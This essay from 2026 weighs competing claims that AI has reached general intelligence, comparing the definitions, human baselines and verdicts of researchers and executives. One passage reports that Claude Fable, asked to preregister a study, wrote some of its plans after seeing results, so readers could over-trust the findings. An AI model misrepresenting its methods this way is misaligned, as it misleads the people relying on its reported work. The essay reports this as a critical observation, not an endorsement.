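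The estimate also rests on benchmark scores, because METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The tasks in that index are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the finding concerns "well specified tasks". Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from the public version of the report, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment more than they would like.

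### Is economic output evidence of intelligence?

Narrow machines can do useful work. Spreadsheets took over a lot of office arithmetic, but people don't consider them intelligent. Output is evidence of general intelligence only if the system produces it by itself across a wide range of work. The Remote Labor Index meets these conditions better than the data on programmers do, because an agent works alone on projects from 23 fields. But it leaves out work that involves talking to clients, which is a large part of many jobs.

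A system's earnings are an even less direct measure of its ability because they depend on prices. When the index launched, the leading agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of what freelancers had received for all of them ($1,720 of $143,991). If demand for cheap logos had been higher, Manus would have earned more with the same skills.

How much weight output deserves also depends on the definition of intelligence. Under OpenAI's 2018 definition, output counts if the system produces it without much help, so Anthropic's faster research would count for less than an acceptable freelance project that an agent finished alone. Under Chollet's definition, a completed project is little evidence of intelligence unless we know how much similar work was in the training data.

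Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the low scores on the Remote Labor Index are weak evidence against a model's general intelligence. Few well-educated adults could animate a pair of earbuds or arrange a song for a given set of instruments, so most would probably fail nearly all the projects. Fable 5.2 may already complete far more of them than any one person could. But an adult could learn one of these trades and keep improving with each client. The index doesn't test this kind of learning, because each project is separate. Evaluators could measure it by giving a model 50 projects in a row from the same client and checking whether the client accepts more of the last ten than of the first ten.

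## Has general intelligence been reached, and on which weighting?

Scores on freelance projects can help an employer choose a model, but they don't settle whether any model has general intelligence. Several researchers and executives gave their verdicts on that question in 2026, and they disagreed about what models can do, how to define general intelligence, what human baseline to use and how much failures should count.

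### Two ways of saying yes

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current AI has general intelligence. Their starting definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't require perfection or universality, because everyone makes mistakes and nobody can do everything. They also accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

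Erika Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

- The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The second is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve.

Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two tiers. The tiers depend mostly on the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. As Johnson describes them, none requires a model to remember last week's work or to give the same answer when asked a question twice. Hallucination also counts for little, since people too have false memories and state them confidently.

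When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had been reached. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to decide for themselves. According to the article, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

Brockman uses the term more loosely, calling AGI "almost this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He cares whether a system works as people would expect "a real AI" to, by learning from its users and adapting to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system stores memories in its weights or in written notes, though this could change its result by 10 points on the ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues.

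Brockman does give some evidence that Astra adapts better than earlier models. OpenAI had written detailed instructions for its models on how to do things at the company, and some of them now make Astra perform worse, which he attributes to its better generalisation. Fortune (2026) adds that he sees computer use as a possible start of the "AGI era" and thinks AGI has come piece by piece rather than all at once.

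None of this gives a human baseline or an acceptable failure rate, so it is hard to say what result would prove Brockman wrong. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler reports that when someone asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman also said that the term no longer has contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

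### Mollick's "almost"

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on the jagged frontier, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He concludes that AGI by this definition has "almost" been reached, though the definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs.

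Taken literally, Mollick's definition is lenient. A system could match 51% of experts at 51% of the tasks, fail all the others and still qualify. He does not fully agree that general intelligence has been reached, because AI still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, so in practice he gives failures more weight than his definition does.

Mollick finds that those failures are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. In one test, he asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second included a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

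Fable also wrote a research paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Mollick thought it was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

Mollick had asked Fable to preregister the paper's study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before looking at the results, but Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. Preregistration is meant to prevent this, so a reader who thought the study was preregistered could have trusted the findings too much. Mollick's tests are also one person's impressions, and he says nobody has fully checked the paper's results.

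### Who says no, and why

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their *Nature* reply to Chen and colleagues. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on a fixed set of tests was never enough. In their view, current models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work.

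They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to recognise people in new photographs, but this doesn't show that they reason abstractly. In a study of how people and models judge news sources, the models' ratings often matched people's. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that has its own weighting:

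intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is how well a system does in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts only about a thousandth as much, so success in a complicated environment can't make up for failure in a much simpler one.

However, "simple" here means that a short program can describe the environment. Noughts and crosses is simple in this sense, but a photograph of coffee mugs is not, so the mug error would not lower the score much. No program can find K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the exact score. The score also depends only on what a system achieves, which fits poorly with the argument that behaviour alone is not enough.

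Some of the article's evidence is now old. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which weakens the claim that models can't handle novelty. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction to Astra, that multiple reports suggested it was "a genuine advance".

In an essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell compares language models with the way people think, without defining AGI or setting a threshold for it. She takes the models' strange errors as evidence that any internal models of the world they have are not like ours. In one example, researchers at Apple found that the models they tested did substantially worse on math word problems when the problems included an irrelevant detail. One problem asked how many kiwis a boy has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday,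 and the added detail was that five of the kiwis were smaller than average.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, treats consistency as a requirement for AGI. He has said that a system that can win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad should not make elementary mistakes when someone phrases a question differently. Under this standard, success on the harder problem makes failure on the easier one count more, because the failure shows that the ability is unreliable.

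ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, says on OpenAI's launch page that Astra effectively reached human level on ARC-AGI-3. But the Australian Computer Society (ACS) quotes ARC Prize as saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In the same piece, the AI researcher Toby Walsh explains that the test covers only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

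| | What AGI requires | Human baseline | Weight of failures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks people can do | Individual people | Light, since people make mistakes too | Yes |
| Brockman | Working like "a real AI" | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Mollick | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Most experts | Heavy where AI is far behind | Almost |
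| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Reliable competence in unfamiliar settings | No particular group | Heavy | No |
| Mitchell | No definition given | How people think and generalise | Heavy when errors are unlike people's | Not humanlike |
| Hassabis | Consistent ability | People's cognitive abilities | Heavy on easy tasks | No |
| ARC Prize | More than success on its test | Members of the public | Not stated for AGI as a whole | Not claimed |

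### Are failures held to a double standard?

Chen and colleagues say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have provided. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, in a comment on Daily Nous, that knowing a person produced an answer is itself relevant evidence, because a large enough lookup table could give the same answers without any intelligence.

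Maudlin's point affects how much to infer from a success. Suppose that, before an exam, each candidate is equally likely to have general ability or lack it, and that 90% of those with the ability pass. Only 1% of people without it pass, but 45% of models without it do, because they have memorised similar material.

| Chance of having general ability | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| After passing | 99% | 67% |
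| After failing | 9% | 15% |

Passing a test is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model than in a person, so asking for more evidence from a model is not necessarily a double standard. Failing a test is also weaker evidence that a model lacks general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes both points qualitatively, arguing that excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't show broad ability and that obvious errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

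The charge of a double standard is therefore fair against a critic who discounts a model's successes but treats one odd error as decisive. It is much weaker against Mitchell or Hassabis, who point to repeated inconsistency. People make mistakes too, but a person who can do olympiad mathematics rarely has lasting trouble with elementary sums.

Chen and colleagues also reject the demand that AGI have a body, calling it an anthropocentric bias. They say people would consider an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story replies that their definition refers to what humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. The alien could be intelligent without being able to do almost all human cognitive tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, similarly objects that the article switches between "general intelligence"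 and "AGI". Mollick avoids this problem by explicitly limiting his definition to work on a computer.

Their defence of slow learning has a similar weakness. They say a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but the slower player may also need ten years to learn the next game. Learning an unfamiliar game in an afternoon is a cognitive task that people can do, so their own definition gives some weight to how quickly a system learns.

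### Who moved the goalposts?

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus answered that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI, from the ten-ability definition he helped develop to ten requirements from a bet, some of which it says look more like superintelligence.

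Marcus can deny that general intelligence has been reached without relying on the bet, because a model that lacked only long-term memory storage would still score below 100 on the ten-ability score. He made a bet about ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024, ten months before the definition appeared. If that is the bet Forrester means, Marcus didn't invent the requirements in response to Astra. The criticism is fairer if he now treats the tasks as necessary for AGI, because few well-educated adults could do the hardest of them.

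Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that people who say general intelligence has been reached have weakened the term by redefining it as success on benchmarks or economically useful work. According to Musser, researchers used to redraw the boundary of general intelligence after each advance to keep machines outside it, and now AI companies are trying to erase it. He writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

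A test for general intelligence can change while the standard stays the same. ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice as models improved. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that passing the first version would not amount to AGI. He said AGI would have arrived when people could no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. New tests are consistent with that standard, although under it one remaining kind of easy task outweighs any number of successes.

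Brockman's position has moved further from the economic standard in OpenAI's Charter, and he has not shown that Astra meets that standard. He is free to prefer another definition, but answering yes under that definition doesn't establish that Astra has reached general intelligence as the Charter defines it.

### One person against many models

Comparisons with people can also go wrong when "AI" means the best of several systems. On AA-Omniscience, the test of expert knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon gave far fewer wrong ones. Someone who took the best figure from each could say that AI is right 68% of the time and wrong only 5%, for a net score of 63. Neither model achieved that score, which is nine points above Carbon's.

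According to Johnson's summary, leading models have reached the first two tiers, which leaves open whether any single model meets every part of them. This objection is weaker now than it was in February, because single models now do well at mathematics, coding and writing. It still applies to anyone who cites one model's mathematics and another's low hallucination rate.

Critics can make the same mistake with failures. Mitchell's examples come from a 2018 network that classified skin lesions, GPT-4's performance on programming questions, and the models in Apple's study. Each example shows a real way that tests can mislead, but together they don't describe any one system's weaknesses.

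Mollick's tests show how hard it is to say what counts as one system. Fable made a film and turned a small keyboard into a games console on its first attempt at each, so he wasn't choosing the best of many runs. For the Auden course, it used other agents to criticise its work and check facts. Those agents can reasonably count as part of Fable's harness, since using them is like a person rereading their own draft. For the research paper, however, Mollick brought in GPT-6 Pro as a reviewer, and it twice found problems that needed fixing, so the result belongs to Fable, GPT-6 Pro and Mollick together.

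His human comparisons vary too. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced Fable's business plan after a semester. A team is a higher standard than one student, but a reasonable one for a system that uses several agents.

### An audit of the definitions

In June, J. E. Aguilera Briones published *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It rates definitions of AGI by how well they would work as public standards, not by whether they are true. A good standard should let independent evaluators reach the same verdict.

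| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear baseline | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at selected tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues, 2023) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
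| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The ten-ability definition, which the paper calls psychometric, gets three high ratings because it comes with tests, fixes its list of abilities in advance and uses the well-educated adult as its baseline. It gets a partial rating on autonomy because it doesn't specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. It also gets a partial rating on stability because it leaves room for discretion in how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the abilities and add them up.

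The weights matter much less to a yes-or-no verdict on AGI than the list of abilities and the pass marks do, because a system needs full marks on every ability to reach 100, whatever the weights.

Despite the high rating for testability, the paper accepts that a test can be repeatable without measuring the same thing in a machine as in a person. The ten-ability and efficient-learning definitions also get identical ratings, although the same system can meet one and fail the other, so the audit can't be used to choose between them.

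Aguilera Briones then examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the first definition could support this claim. The ten-ability definition did not, because it requires parity across all ten abilities. The efficient-learning definition did not either, partly because the best competition entry in 2025 scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Leading models now score far higher on that test, so that part of the argument needs new evidence.

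The audit also needs independent checks, since Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone and says other evaluators still have to test the method. The paper includes a second, unscored audit of who writes a definition, who benefits from its verdict and who can change it. A company's interest in declaring that general intelligence has been reached doesn't make its definition wrong, but it is a good reason to want someone else to certify the result.

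### Different purposes need different weights

A rating of dangerous capabilities should depend on what a model can do at its best, not on whether it fails at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

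When a model works unsupervised, its worst performance matters more than its best, because a company can't always undo a harmful mistake. If a model completes 98% of routine jobs without causing harm, and each job is independent of the others, its chance of completing 200 jobs without causing harm is only about 2%. Rare successes can still make a model dangerous, because an attacker can usually ignore failed attempts. A model that breaks into a well-protected system in only 2% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200.

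The two purposes can also need different thresholds of evidence. According to the June audit, a definition meant to trigger protective action should tolerate some false alarms, because missing a real danger can be worse. Someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised should tolerate fewer false findings that it is ready. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese told reporters that models need to be more trustworthy as they do more on their own.

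A claim of generality depends on breadth, so a missing ability counts against it even if a particular job doesn't require that ability. Astra's cybersecurity rating is evidence of exceptional ability in one field, and an employer's good experience with Astra is evidence about that employer's work. Neither shows how well Astra would do across the range of tasks people can do.

The audit also allows for purposes that don't need a verdict, such as coordination, where a definition can be vaguer than one used to decide whether AGI has arrived. Brockman's "mission concept" may work well for coordinating a company's research, but his statement that "we're there" is a verdict and needs a definition that other people can apply.
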